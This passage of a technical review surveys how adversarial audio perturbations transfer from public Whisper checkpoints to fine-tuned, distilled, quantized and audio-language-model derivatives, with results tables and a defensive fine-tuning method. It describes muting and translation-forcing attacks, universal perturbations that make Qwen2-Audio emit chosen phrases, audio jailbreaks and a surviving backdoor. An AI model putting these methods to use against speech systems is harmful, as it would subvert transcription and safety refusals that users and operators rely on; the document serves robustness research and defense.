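Raina and Gales tested only medium, because smaller models translate too poorly to make good targets, so they report no transfer figures. The argument about the end token suggests that transfer would be poor, since the instruction to translate has no sound either. But with the strong prefix for Russian, 167 outputs began with "however, it is clear that", compared with one output without the attack. The prefix may therefore work partly by causing Whisper to recognize an English phrase, after which the decoder continues in English. Other sizes might recognize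 the same phrase, particularly in a prefix this loud, which would help the attack transfer.

### A universal perturbation built to transfer

Universal attacks can also aim just to cause errors, a much looser goal. Even these attacks don't always transfer. The universal perturbation that Xie and colleagues computed on wav2vec 2.0 barely affected Whisper small. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Whispering Under the Eaves*, had far more success against Whisper large-v3 with AudioShield, a tool meant to protect phone and internet calls from automated surveillance. Its users don't know which recognizer an eavesdropper has, so they need one perturbation that works on many.

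AudioShield uses the encoder and decoder of VITS, a speech synthesis network. The encoder converts a recording x into a code, the tool adds the same perturbation δ to the code of every recording, and the decoder turns the result back into sound:

x′ = Dec(Enc(x) + δ), with every entry of δ capped at 0.5

Jin and colleagues compute δ on DeepSpeech2, which shares neither weights nor architecture with Whisper. They first synthesize several spoken versions of a short phrase, such as "open the door". They scale down the code of each version as far as they can while DeepSpeech2 still recognizes the phrase, and use the best one as the starting value of δ. They then optimize δ so that DeepSpeech2 outputs the phrase whatever the speaker says, while a second term in the loss ties δ to the code of the synthesized phrase. They add random noise to the code during training to discourage overfitting.

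On other recognizers, Jin and colleagues count AudioShield as successful if at least half of the characters in the transcript are wrong, whether or not the phrase appears. By this measure it succeeded on 85% of 2,000 test clips with Whisper large-v3, and the WER was 96.8%. The WER excludes 23 clips where recognition fell into repetition loops, which would have inflated it. Three earlier universal attacks, which add noise to the waveform, gave WERs between 41% and 76%. On commercial services from Google, Amazon, iFLYTEK and Alibaba, AudioShield produced WERs of 83% to 90%.

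The term that ties δ to the phrase helped but was not essential. Without it, the WERs on the four commercial services were still between 70% and 78%. Jin and colleagues did not repeat this comparison on Whisper.

It is less clear how much of the damage comes from adversarial optimization. The attacked speech had much lower quality than the original recordings, scoring 2.45 compared with 3.99 on NISQA, an automatic five-point measure of speech quality, though the earlier universal attacks scored only between 1.3 and 1.7. Human listeners gave it an average of 2.91 out of five. Jin and colleagues do not report how many words the listeners understood, or the WER for speech that passes through VITS without the perturbation. Liao and colleagues ran both checks on their own attack with resynthesized speech.

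AudioShield and the muting segment differ in almost every way that could affect transfer. AudioShield alters the whole recording and can succeed by causing any large error, whereas the muting segment lasts less than a second and must make the model produce one unnatural token. AudioShield's perturbation also starts as faint speech, which any recognizer has to process, while the muting segment sounds like static.

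AudioShield's perturbation came from an unrelated recognizer and worked on many others, so its success on large-v3 is not evidence that Whisper models share weaknesses. Testing an untargeted universal perturbation computed on Whisper tiny against base would be more informative. If it kept about half of its effect, as input-specific perturbations do, then the muting segment most likely failed to transfer because of its goal. If it had no effect on base, the more likely cause would be that a universal perturbation has to work on every recording, which may push the optimization towards features specific to one model.

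## From a public base model to its fine-tuned versions

Whisper models of different sizes share no weights, but a fine-tuned model starts with all the weights of its base model. Organisations that fine-tune Whisper on their own recordings often keep the result private, assuming that attackers can't compute perturbations for a model they can't download. Nafez and colleagues tested this assumption by computing perturbations only on the public base models.

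Their attacker has the base model's weights and gradients and knows that the private model descends from it. The attacker has no access to the private model's weights or training data, and does not query the private model while computing the perturbation. PGD works by making the correct transcript less likely, so the attacker also needs that transcript, which anyone with the recording can write. The goal is to make automatic transcripts of the speech unreliable, for example to evade moderation, keyword search or compliance monitoring.

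### Twelve fine-tuned models

Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned four public models separately on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic: Whisper medium, Whisper large-v3-turbo, XLSR and MMS-1B. XLSR is a large wav2vec 2.0 model that covers 53 languages, and MMS-1B has about a billion parameters and covers more than 1,000 languages. Both take the raw waveform as input and use CTC.

The training data for each language was about 30 hours of Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud. Training consisted of four passes over the data with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

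The attack ran for 50 steps on the base model with an SNR of at least 27 dB, and halved its step size whenever the loss had not improved for ten steps. After the attack, the Polish recordings scored 0.97 out of 1 for intelligibility and 3.0 out of a maximum of 4.5 for sound quality, both measured automatically.

The attack raised the average WER of the twelve fine-tuned models from 16.4% to 92.6%. The models are generally less fragile than this. Compressing the Polish recordings with a low-bitrate codec for mobile calls raised the WER of the fine-tuned Whisper medium only from 9.6% to 17.8%.

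### How much of the damage survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuning also makes a model more accurate on clean speech, so the fairest comparison is between the increases in WER:

surviving share = (attacked WER − clean WER of the derivative) / (attacked WER − clean WER of the base model)

For Whisper medium in Polish, the attack raises the derivative's WER by 77.1 points (from 9.6% to 86.7%) and the base model's by 102.8 points (from 15.3% to 118.1%). The surviving share is 77.1/102.8, or 75%. The last column of the table gives the share calculated from the character error rate (CER), which counts wrong characters instead of wrong words.

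| Model | Language | Base WER, clean → attacked | Fine-tuned WER, clean → attacked | Surviving share, WER | Surviving share, CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | Polish | 15.3 → 118.1% | 9.6 → 86.7% | 75% | 56% |
| Whisper medium | Portuguese | 22.2 → 147.9% | 12.5 → 83.6% | 57% | 51% |
| Whisper medium | Arabic | 38.4 → 164.2% | 24.7 → 110.0% | 68% | 68% |
| Whisper turbo | Polish | 13.4 → 128.0% | 9.6 → 68.4% | 51% | 41% |
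| Whisper turbo | Portuguese | 16.9 → 158.6% | 12.6 → 75.8% | 45% | 45% |
| Whisper turbo | Arabic | 37.2 → 158.4% | 24.9 → 106.1% | 67% | 68% |
| XLSR | Polish | 18.8 → 102.0% | 12.2 → 86.2% | 89% | 86% |
| XLSR | Portuguese | 30.0 → 117.2% | 19.8 → 109.9% | 103% | 99% |
| XLSR | Arabic | 35.0 → 124.9% | 22.9 → 105.1% | 91% | 81% |
| MMS-1B | Polish | 12.9 → 104.7% | 8.9 → 84.0% | 82% | 70% |
| MMS-1B | Portuguese | 19.8 → 171.0% | 14.2 → 97.9% | 55% | 61% |
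| MMS-1B | Arabic | 34.1 → 136.4% | 24.7 → 97.3% | 71% | 73% |

Averaged over all twelve pairs, the increase is 76 points on the derivatives and 111 points on the base models, so 68% of the damage transfers to the derivatives. Measured in characters, the figure is 64%.

The share can exceed 100%, as it does for XLSR in Portuguese, because fine-tuning changes a model's sensitivity as well as its similarity to the base model. The linear account of transfer makes this explicit. Write g_b and g_d for the gradients of the base model's loss and the derivative's loss, and a for the share of the derivative's sensitivity that lies on samples where the two gradients have the same sign. Then

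surviving share of the rise in loss ≈ (‖g_d‖₁ / ‖g_b‖₁) · (2a − 1)

If fine-tuning left the overall sensitivity unchanged, a share of 75% would put *a* at about 0.88, and 51% would put it at about 0.76. These values are only illustrative, since the formula describes loss rather than words. But they show that an attack can still do most of its damage to a derivative that differs from its base model on a fair part of the signal.

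Fine-tuning reduced the damage least on XLSR. A likely reason is that its "base" was already a fine-tuned recognizer, as its clean WER of 18.8% in Polish shows. The team's training was therefore at least the model's second round of fine-tuning and may have changed it less.

Fine-tuned Whisper turbo kept the smallest share of its base model's rise in WER in all three languages, though in Arabic it was almost level with Whisper medium. The base versions of turbo and medium were about equally easy to disrupt, so any extra resistance in turbo appeared only after fine-tuning. Nafez and colleagues do not explain this difference, and they give no error bars because repeating the training and attacks would have taken too much computing time. With about four hours of test speech per language, chance can hardly explain an average rise of 76 points. It is less clear whether a second training run would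 reproduce the difference between turbo and medium.

### More training data hardly helps

Nafez and colleagues also ran two smaller experiments, fine-tuning Whisper medium on about 2.5 hours of Finnish speech and 2.3 hours of Vietnamese speech, which they expanded fourfold by altering the recordings. The WER under attack was 96.3% for Finnish and 94.3% for Vietnamese, and the surviving shares were 71% and 56%. The Finnish share falls within the range for Whisper medium after 30 hours of training, and the Vietnamese share is just below it.

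At the other extreme, the team fine-tuned Whisper medium and XLSR on 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech. They tested each model on ten hours of held-out recordings, first after 30 hours of training speech and then every 100 hours. Between 30 and 1,000 hours, the WER under attack fell by only four to five points and remained near 82%. The clean WER also fell, so the increase caused by the attack shrank by even less.

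Nafez and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability is fundamental and doesn't come from a shortage of training data. Their evidence supports the second claim well for ordinary fine-tuning in one language. The claim that the vulnerability is fundamental is harder to support, because the fine-tuning made just one pass over 1,000 hours of audio, about 0.15% of the 680,000 hours used to train the original Whisper models. Longer training or a higher learning rate could move a model further from its base, but could also erase some of the abilities that made the base model worth using.

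Results from other kinds of attack also suggest that the amount of fine-tuning matters little. Olivier and colleagues tried to make fine-tuned versions of wav2vec 2.0 Base output a chosen sentence, and succeeded 56% of the time on the version fine-tuned on 960 hours of transcribed speech and 54% on the version fine-tuned on 100 hours. *GhostWord* (2026) studied backdoors, hidden responses to a trigger that an attacker trains into a model's weights. Fine-tuning Whisper small on clean data lowered one backdoor's success rate only from 90.8% to 86.0%. This is further evidence that ordinary fine-tuning leaves much of a model's behavior in place, although a backdoor is not an adversarial perturbation.

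### Invented sentences and broken words

Nafez and colleagues attribute Whisper's WERs above 100% mainly to text that the decoder inserts, either in repetition loops or as fluent but unrelated passages. Unlike Whisper's decoder, CTC models don't build on their earlier output. They produce one output per frame, which limits transcript length and keeps errors local.

CTC models can still exceed 100% WER by breaking words apart. In one example, a three-word Polish phrase came out as five fragments, with "zbiory" (harvests) split into "z biory". This counts as three substitutions and two insertions, a WER of 167%, but only about a third of the characters are wrong and a reader could guess part of the phrase.

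By contrast, Whisper transcribed the Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit. The sentence has ten words and the output has seven, none of them correct, so the WER is 100%, with no insertions. This transcript scores better than the broken Polish phrase, but Nafez and colleagues point out that it is more dangerous in practice, because a fluent transcript gives the reader no sign that anything went wrong.

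They illustrate the two patterns with examples but do not count insertions, deletions and substitutions separately, so it is unclear how common Whisper's loops were. The average error rates do not show this either. Under attack, the Whisper medium base model had a WER of 164.2% and a CER of 85.2% in Arabic, while MMS-1B had similar rates in Portuguese (171.0% and 84.9%). Long inserted passages should have raised Whisper's CER along with its WER, so either the extra words were mostly short or much of the original text remained in the transcripts.

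Fine-tuning does make the damage less complete when measured by character error rate (CER). In Polish, the attack left the Whisper medium base model with a CER of 83.2% and its derivative with 46.0%. The derivative still had a WER of 86.7%, so some of its wrong words must have been close to the right ones.

### Is the attack as strong as a white-box attack?

Nafez and colleagues describe the attack as having "near-white-box effectiveness" against private models. Checking this would require attacking each ordinary fine-tuned model using that model's own gradients, but they report white-box results only for models they had trained to resist attacks. For the ordinary Polish and Portuguese versions of Whisper medium and XLSR, they use the transferred attack's WERs of 84% to 110% as a lower bound on what a white-box attack would achieve, which doesn't show how close the two attacks are.

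Assuming a white-box attack would drive a derivative to the same WER as its base model, the transferred attack would achieve roughly 81% to 93% of the white-box increase in WER on XLSR, 53% to 71% on Whisper medium and 43% to 61% on turbo. By this estimate, "near-white-box" would describe the XLSR results but not the turbo results.

The resistant models provide a check on the first estimate. Some of them went through standard adversarial training, which adds perturbations computed on the model's own current weights to the training data. The Polish version of Whisper medium had a WER of 12.9% on clean speech, 44.0% under perturbations from the base model and 57.0% under a white-box attack, so the transferred attack raised WER by 71% as much as the white-box attack did. In Portuguese the figure was 64%. For XLSR it was only 44% to 45%, whereas the first estimate was higher for XLSR than for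 Whisper. Adversarial training may change a model in ways that ordinary fine-tuning does not, so these figures can't replace the missing measurement.

For Whisper, the transferred attack is clearly weaker than a white-box one by both estimates. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants to make a transcript useless, since a WER of 87% does that about as well as one of 118%. It would matter more to an attacker who needs a particular output or has to keep the perturbation much quieter than 27 dB.

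### How much of this is due to inherited weights?

A high WER on the derivative does not prove that it inherited the vulnerability from its base model. In experiments by Olivier and colleagues, perturbations from unrelated models ruined transcripts, but in experiments by Xie and colleagues, such perturbations barely affected Whisper small. The damage from an unrelated source evidently depends on the attack, so a useful control has to run the same attack on a source model that is not the derivative's ancestor.

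Nafez and colleagues report no such control, though they had everything they needed to run one by testing the perturbations from the public turbo model on the fine-tuned versions of Whisper medium. The language, the recordings, the attack and its loudness would have stayed the same. The only difference would have been that the fine-tuned models did not inherit their weights from the attacked model.

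Some of the damage to Whisper derivatives might have occurred even without inherited weights. Whisper tiny and base share no weights, yet Gao and colleagues found that about half of the white-box damage carried over between them at 30 dB. That is not far below the 45% to 75% that survived in the derivatives. The comparison is loose, because tiny and base are much easier to disrupt than medium or turbo, and because Gao and colleagues measured transfer against a white-box attack on the target itself.

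Experiments that do include a control mostly suggest that fine-tuned models inherit their base model's vulnerabilities. When Wu and colleagues attacked a recognizer built on a frozen HuBERT, perturbations computed on HuBERT raised the WER from 0% to 26.8%. Perturbations of similar loudness computed on wav2vec 2.0 raised it to 1.9%, and random noise raised it to 0.05%. In a system that used the same encoder to identify what a speaker wants done, accuracy fell from 100% to 69.7% with perturbations from HuBERT and to 98.3% with those from wav2vec 2.0.

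Transfer is easy for the attacker when fine-tuning leaves the encoder frozen, because the source and target share the weights under attack. For fine-tuning that updates the encoder, some evidence comes from images. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) found that adversarial images transferred better between a network and its fine-tuned version than between two independently trained networks.

*As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) found that vision systems built on public models inherited those models' weaknesses. But perturbations from a model with a different kind of image encoder also transferred well, and on two of the target systems they did more damage than perturbations from a matching encoder. Inherited weights may therefore help an attacker without being necessary, and a strong source model can sometimes make up for being unrelated to the target.

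### Adapters, chosen sentences and universal sounds

Developers who want to save memory often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the base model's weights untouched. For a chosen weight matrix W, it trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product:

W′ = W + BA

In Whisper medium, a typical attention matrix is 1,024 by 1,024. If the inner dimension of BA is 8, training adjusts 16,384 numbers instead of about a million. The finished model still contains all the weights the attacker used, so a perturbation from the base model might transfer at least as well as it does after full fine-tuning. This needs testing, because a small number of trained values can still change the model's behavior substantially.

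No published test seems to cover Whisper models with adapters. The closest evidence comes from *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024), which computed untargeted perturbations on public vision transformers and applied them to fine-tuned versions. Models were more vulnerable when fine-tuning had trained only a small share of their parameters than when it had trained all of them. If the same is true of speech, the share of attacks that still work on fully fine-tuned Whisper models would understate the risk for models with adapters.

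There is a similar gap in the evidence for other kinds of attack. Nafez and colleagues tested only untargeted perturbations, each computed for one recording and delivered as a file, and playing the audio through a loudspeaker could weaken the effect. They correctly argue that a model that keeps the correct transcript under every untargeted attack would also be safe from targeted ones. But a derivative that loses the correct transcript will not necessarily write the attacker's sentence. The best indication that it might comes from wav2vec 2.0, where Olivier and colleagues measured targeted success of 53% to 73% between models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights.

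Research on audio language models that contain Whisper's encoder doesn't show whether attacks transfer from a base model to its fine-tuned versions either. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) and *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) both describe universal attacks on one such model, Qwen2-Audio. To develop the attacks, both used Qwen2-Audio's own weights, not the public Whisper checkpoint, so their success rates are not evidence of transfer.

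Testing the muting segment on a fine-tuned derivative would be informative. Raina and colleagues say it is unsurprising that each segment works on only one Whisper model, because every model represents sound very differently. A derivative starts with the same representation as its base model, and fine-tuning may not change it much. A segment trained on Whisper medium could therefore still silence a fine-tuned Whisper medium, even though it has no effect on Whisper small. If it failed on the derivative, its ability to trigger the end token would have to be far more sensitive to small changes in the weights than the weaknesses that untargeted attacks exploit.

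## Distilled models, later Whisper releases and systems that reuse the Whisper encoder

Some models reuse only part of a Whisper checkpoint, whereas a fine-tuned derivative has the same layers as its base model. Distil-Whisper keeps the encoder and two decoder layers, turbo has an eighth of large-v3's decoder layers, and audio language models such as Qwen2-Audio replace Whisper's decoder with a general language model.

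There appear to be no published tests of transfer from large-v2 to large-v3, from large-v3 to turbo, from a Whisper teacher to its distilled student, or from a Whisper checkpoint to a quantized copy (one that stores its weights in fewer bits). For these pairs, transfer has to be inferred from what the models share and from experiments on other models.

### Distil-Whisper: the same encoder, a shorter decoder

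Gandhi and colleagues built distil-large-v2 from large-v2 and distil-medium.en from medium.en. Each student has its teacher's whole encoder and two decoder layers, which started as copies of the teacher's first and last. They removed the layers in between, 30 for large-v2 and 22 for medium.en. They then trained only the decoder, for eight passes over about 21,000 hours of public speech. Each student learned to reproduce large-v2's transcripts and to match its own teacher's probabilities for every possible next token.

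An attack designed only to shift the encoder's output, like the one Wu and colleagues used on self-supervised models, must therefore shift it by the same amount in teacher and student. The shift can still damage their transcripts to different degrees, because the two decoders may not be equally robust to it.

Most attacks also use the decoder's gradients. With large-v2 as the source and distil-large-v2 as the target, the gradients of the two losses are

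gₛ = Jᵀuₛ and gₜ = Jᵀuₜ

where J describes how the encoder's output responds to each audio sample, and uₛ and uₜ describe how each model's loss responds to the encoder's output. J is the same for both models, so they can differ only in u.

A shared J can make attacks transfer even when the decoders disagree. Suppose the audio has two samples, and the encoder multiplies changes in the first by 10 and changes in the second by 1. If uₛ = (1, 1) and uₜ = (1, −1), the decoders' sensitivities are unrelated, but the audio gradients are (10, 1) and (10, −1). One full-size step computed on the source then raises the target's loss by 9ε, compared with 11ε for a white-box attack, so 82% of the gain transfers. If the encoder were equally sensitive to both samples, none of it would transfer. Real encoders are probably more sensitive to some changes than to others, which is a reason to expect strong untargeted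 transfer from teacher to student.

Attacks that depend on a particular decoder decision are less certain to transfer, because distillation trains the student to match its teacher on ordinary speech but not on adversarial noise. For example, a muting segment made for medium.en might not trigger the end token in distil-medium.en. Raina and colleagues tested only the original Whisper sizes up to medium.

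Experiments on images suggest that distillation can pass on weaknesses even without shared weights. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) compared a small student network, distilled from a larger teacher, with an independently trained network of the same kind as the student. Adversarial images made for the teacher fooled the independent network 44.2% of the time and the student more often. A control with images made for a different network showed that distillation had not simply made the student easier to fool in general. The student resembled its teacher less when the two were not both convolutional networks, but Distil-Whisper's students have the same kind of layers as their teachers.

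WER could understate how well attacks transfer from Whisper to Distil-Whisper. Gandhi and colleagues found that Distil-Whisper hallucinates less than Whisper on long recordings, so the same perturbation might cause fewer insertions in its transcripts but just as many deletions and substitutions.

Developers can also run the teacher and student together using speculative decoding. The student proposes several tokens, and the teacher checks them in a single pass and keeps only those that match its own predictions. The final transcript is the same as the teacher would produce alone, so a perturbation that fooled the teacher would still work. One that fooled only the student would slow the system down without changing the transcript.

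### From large-v2 to large-v3

Large-v3 differs from large-v2 in its finer spectrogram, larger training set and extra language token for Cantonese. In the model card, OpenAI reports that large-v3 makes 10% to 20% fewer errors than large-v2, but does not state whether training started from large-v2's weights. The first encoder layer cannot be an unchanged copy, because it takes 128 numbers per time step instead of 80. Nearly all the other layers have the same shape in both models, so OpenAI could have copied them. Comparing the weights in the two public checkpoints might show whether it did.

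Large-v3's new front end should do little to prevent transfer. Both models compute the sound's energy at 201 frequencies from each 25-millisecond window of 400 samples. Large-v2 then combines these values into 80 overlapping bands, and large-v3 into 128. A perturbation that changes large-v2's spectrogram will therefore almost always change large-v3's, but some of the fine detail in a perturbation made for large-v3 may average out in large-v2's wider bands.

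The only thing large-v3 is confirmed to have inherited from large-v2 is the four million hours of transcripts that large-v2 produced for its training. These transcripts contain only the words large-v2 chose, so they carry less information about the model than the full probabilities used for Distil-Whisper. If large-v3 inherited nothing else, transfer between the two should resemble transfer between Whisper sizes, where untargeted perturbations kept about half of their effect between tiny and base. If it also inherited weights, transfer between a model and its fine-tuned derivative would be a closer comparison, although two passes over five million hours would be unusually long for fine-tuning.

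The closest experiment tested the same adversarial audio on both large-v2 and large-v3. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* hid ten spoken commands in songs, using small versions of four recognizers from outside the Whisper family to make the audio. All ten commands worked on large-v2, which OpenAI's online service was running, and on large-v3, at an average SNR of 23.5 dB.

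A command counted as a success if at least one audio file carrying it was transcribed exactly, so different files may have worked on the two releases. The perturbations also started as faint recordings of the commands. People listening twice through headphones could make out 23% of the commands, so some of the original speech was audible. The result shows that a loud enough attack can work despite the change of front end, but it provides little evidence about weaknesses that large-v3 might share with large-v2 in particular.

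### From large-v3 to turbo

OpenAI's card for *Whisper large-v3-turbo* describes turbo as "the exact same model" as large-v3 except that it has four decoder layers instead of 32. The card also describes turbo as fine-tuned. Neither the card nor the release note reproduced in the blog post *Whisper large-v3-turbo* mentions freezing the encoder, so fine-tuning may have changed turbo's encoder, whereas Distil-Whisper's encoder was left unchanged.

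If turbo kept large-v3's encoder unchanged, the argument about shared gradients applies to it. If the encoder changed, turbo is more like a fine-tuned derivative with most of its decoder removed. Nafez and colleagues found that attacks on turbo did 45% to 67% as much damage to its fine-tuned derivatives as to turbo itself, but they did not test transfer between large-v3 and turbo. OpenAI trained turbo on far more speech than the 30 hours used for each derivative, so turbo may differ more from large-v3 than those derivatives differ from turbo.

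Strong transfer would help attackers, because turbo has about half as many parameters as large-v3 and therefore takes less compute to attack. But a prefix that makes large-v3 translate instead of transcribing might not work on turbo even if other attacks transfer, because OpenAI left translation out of turbo's additional training and turbo translates poorly.

### Copies with less precise weights

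A quantized copy keeps every layer of the original model but has rounded weights. BaseRT, software for running models on Apple computers, offers builds of OpenAI's large-v3 that take up 3.1 GB with 16 bits per weight, 1.7 GB with mostly 8-bit weights, and about 1 GB with mostly 4-bit weights. Only the linear layers are rounded. BaseRT rates the 8-bit build as equal to the 16-bit one in transcription quality.

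In a simple rounding scheme, 8 bits provide 255 evenly spaced values from −M to M, where M is the size of the largest weight in a group. Neighbouring values are M/127 apart, so rounding moves no weight by more than half of that, or about 0.4% of M. With 4 bits and 15 values, the limit is M/14, or about 7% of M. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves much of an untargeted attack's effect intact, so 8-bit rounding probably does too, but the effect of 4-bit rounding is harder to predict.

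However, *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) found that adversarial examples transferred very poorly between full-precision and quantized image classifiers, and between classifiers quantized to different numbers of bits. It attributes this partly to misaligned gradients and partly to rounding that cancels the perturbation's effect. But some of the networks tested also rounded their activations, the values passed from layer to layer, which can remove small changes outright. BaseRT's description mentions rounding only for the model's stored parameters.

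Running a speech recognizer in a different standard number format can weaken an attack on it. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) optimized adversarial recordings for 4,000 steps each, then ran the recognizers in 32-bit precision and in two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16. When the format changed, the attacks weakened most on recognizers trained in BF16, which stores the fewest digits of each number.

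This matters for Whisper because precision often depends on the hardware. The sample code on OpenAI's model card loads large-v3 in 16-bit precision if the computer has a suitable graphics processor and in 32-bit precision otherwise. Two people running the same checkpoint can therefore get slightly different results from the same file.

The sensitivity reported in *PVP* is probably greatest for attacks that stop as soon as they succeed. *PVP* used Carlini and Wagner's method, which looks for a small perturbation that produces a chosen transcript. The result can lie just past the source model's decision boundary, where a rounding error may be enough to undo it. An untargeted attack that maximizes the loss leaves more room for error, so a targeted attack may fail on a quantized Whisper that is still vulnerable to untargeted ones. An attacker could optimize over several numerical formats at once,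 much as *CommanderSong* added noise to make its samples more robust.

### Audio language models

An audio language model can transcribe speech, answer questions about it or follow spoken instructions. In Qwen2-Audio, the encoder from Whisper large-v3 turns sound into vectors, a pooling layer halves their number to 750 per 30 seconds of audio, and a language model, Qwen-7B, uses them to write the answer. The system does not use Whisper's decoder. The developers trained the system in three further stages, which may have changed the encoder.

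Most attacks on these systems use the system's own weights. Ma and colleagues trained separate muting segments for Qwen2-Audio and for Granite-Speech, whose encoder is a Conformer unrelated to Whisper. The table shows the share of LibriSpeech recordings for which each system returned nothing. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, while beam search compares several possible outputs.

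| Segment length | Qwen2-Audio, greedy | Qwen2-Audio, beam search | Granite-Speech, greedy | Granite-Speech, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 s | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1.6 s | 95.5% | 95.8% | 74.0% | 17.3% |
| 3.2 s | 100% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 46.0% |
| 6.4 s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81.1% |

A 0.64-second segment was enough to mute Whisper medium. Ma and colleagues attribute the need for longer segments to the larger size of these systems, but this is hard to confirm. Nobody has reported a muting segment for large-v3, so the extra length could be due to the encoder or the language model. Qwen2-Audio was easier to mute than Granite-Speech, but this does not show that Whisper's encoder is unusually weak, because Granite-Speech's default beam search favours longer outputs, which makes muting harder.

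Ma and colleagues did not test either segment on the other system. A segment made for Whisper large-v3 would probably not mute Qwen2-Audio, even if the encoders were identical, because it would be optimized to trigger the end token in Whisper's decoder, which Qwen2-Audio doesn't have.

Attacks on the encoder alone are more likely to transfer. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* trained universal perturbations that push Qwen2-Audio's encoder output towards its output for a spoken phrase, without using the language model's gradients. On three datasets not used in training, Qwen2-Audio produced the chosen text 73% to 93% of the time on average, depending on the phrase. The lowest figure is for "Hey Qwen", where spellings such as "quinn" also counted as successes. Random noise with the same amplitude cap never worked.

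The paper argues that this attack should transfer because many systems reuse the same public encoders, but it tested only Qwen2-Audio. The argument is sound if developers leave the encoder unchanged. A perturbation computed on public Whisper would then produce the same encoder output in every such system, and a system that can process the spoken phrase should also respond to audio with nearly the same encoding. If developers train the encoder further, the match will be less exact, and experiments on fine-tuned Whisper models have not measured how reliably an attacker's chosen phrase still transfers after such training.

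Simply disturbing the encoder is less effective. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026) trained a perturbation to move the output of Qwen2-Audio's encoder as far as possible from its clean value. The perturbation produced a WER of 55%, measured against the system's own transcripts of clean speech, while random noise of similar loudness produced 21%. With an amplitude cap ten times lower, the perturbation produced 28% and the noise 21%. A large shift in the encoder's output can evidently leave many words intact, so the same shift in two systems might not do equal damage.

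Sadasivan and colleagues also report transfer, but between different instructions to the same system. A sound that made Qwen2-Audio output a wake phrase worked every time, both with the default instructions and with new ones to ignore background noise. They leave transfer between different audio language models to future work.

*SoundBreak* (2026) tested transfer between systems with different encoders, using models that process sound, video and text. Its best attack on an audio encoder succeeded 89% of the time on one set of questions about videos, but such attacks did not transfer to systems with other encoders. This fits the idea that transfer depends on a shared encoder, but confirming it would require testing two systems with the same encoder in the same experiment.

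*GRM* (2026) seems to have come closest to using a public Whisper model against these systems. It studies jailbreaks, which are attacks that make a system comply with requests it should refuse. *GRM* used Whisper large-v3 to help choose which frequency bands to alter in attacks on three systems built on large-v3's encoder, then repeated the process with turbo.

| System attacked | Success, bands chosen with large-v3 | Success, bands chosen with turbo | Overlap between the chosen bands |
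|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 92.3% | 89.4% | 72.9% |
| MERaLiON | 92.3% | 77.9% | 64.1% |
| LLaMA-Omni2 | 81.7% | 54.9% | 28.1% |

Choosing bands with turbo gave worse results than choosing them with large-v3 for all three systems, and the gap was largest where the two models' choices differed most. The comparison does not show whether this difference comes from the models' encoders or their decoders. It also provides only indirect evidence about transfer, because *GRM* trained new perturbations after each choice of bands and never transferred a finished perturbation from Whisper to another system.

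## Fine-tuning that reduces inherited vulnerability

Developers who fine-tune Whisper can train their version to resist perturbations computed on the public base model, which anyone can download. Nafez and colleagues proposed a training method for this, TransferBreaker, and tested it on the same four public models and three languages they had used to measure the problem. They also attacked the defended models with perturbations computed on several models, ranging from the public base model to the private model itself, and the differences between these attacks show how much closely related models share.

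### Standard adversarial fine-tuning

Standard adversarial fine-tuning trains the model to transcribe recordings correctly despite perturbations computed on its own current weights. This prepares the model for white-box attacks but also helps against transferred ones. Across the twelve combinations of model and language, perturbations from the base model produced an average WER of 42.8% after this training, compared with 92.6% after ordinary fine-tuning.

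An attacker who has only the base model has to rely on its gradients. Nafez and colleagues therefore compute training perturbations on the frozen base model instead. For quiet perturbations, a linear approximation shows what each kind of training minimises:

standard: ℓ + ε · ‖gₜ‖₁

base-model perturbations: ℓ + ε · ‖gₜ‖₁ · (2a − 1)

Here ℓ is the loss on clean speech, gₜ is the gradient of the fine-tuned model's loss, and a is again the share of that gradient on samples where its sign agrees with the base model's. Standard training can shrink the second term only by making the model less sensitive to small changes of every kind. Training on base-model perturbations can also shrink it by lowering a. The model then remains sensitive, but to different changes than the base model is.

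The results for Whisper medium in Polish fit this account. After standard adversarial fine-tuning, perturbations from the base model raised WER by 31.1 points and a white-box attack raised it by 44.1. After training on base-model perturbations alone, the increases were 11.4 and 54.8 points, so this model was much harder to attack from the base model but easier to attack with its own gradients.

Nafez and colleagues argue that standard training is too demanding for a speech recognizer, which has to resist every possible perturbation while predicting a long sequence of tokens from a large vocabulary. Doubling standard training from four passes over the data to eight reduced the WER under attacks from the base model only slightly, from 44.0% to 41.5%, while four passes with base-model perturbations lowered it to 22.4%.

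### The three parts of TransferBreaker

The first part of TransferBreaker is training on base-model perturbations. Each perturbation takes ten steps of PGD with momentum, at an SNR of at least 22 dB. This limit allows about three times as much perturbation power as the 27 dB limit in the tests, which compensates for using ten steps instead of 50.

The second part is a penalty on the encoder's output:

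(1/d) · ‖hₜ(x + δ) − h_b(x)‖₂²

where hₜ and h_b are the encoder outputs of the fine-tuned model and the base model, and d is the number of values compared. The penalty is small when the fine-tuned encoder responds to perturbed speech as the base encoder responds to the clean recording. The idea came from models trained on base-model perturbations alone. Under attack, the recordings with the most wrong characters tended to be those whose encoder output had moved furthest.

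A penalty that ties a fine-tuned model to its base need not make attacks transfer more easily, because the reference is the base model's output on clean speech, while the attack exploits its response to perturbed speech. In Polish, Whisper medium's WER under attack was 28.4% without the penalty, 26.6% when the reference was the fine-tuned model's own output on clean speech, and 24.2% when it was the base model's.

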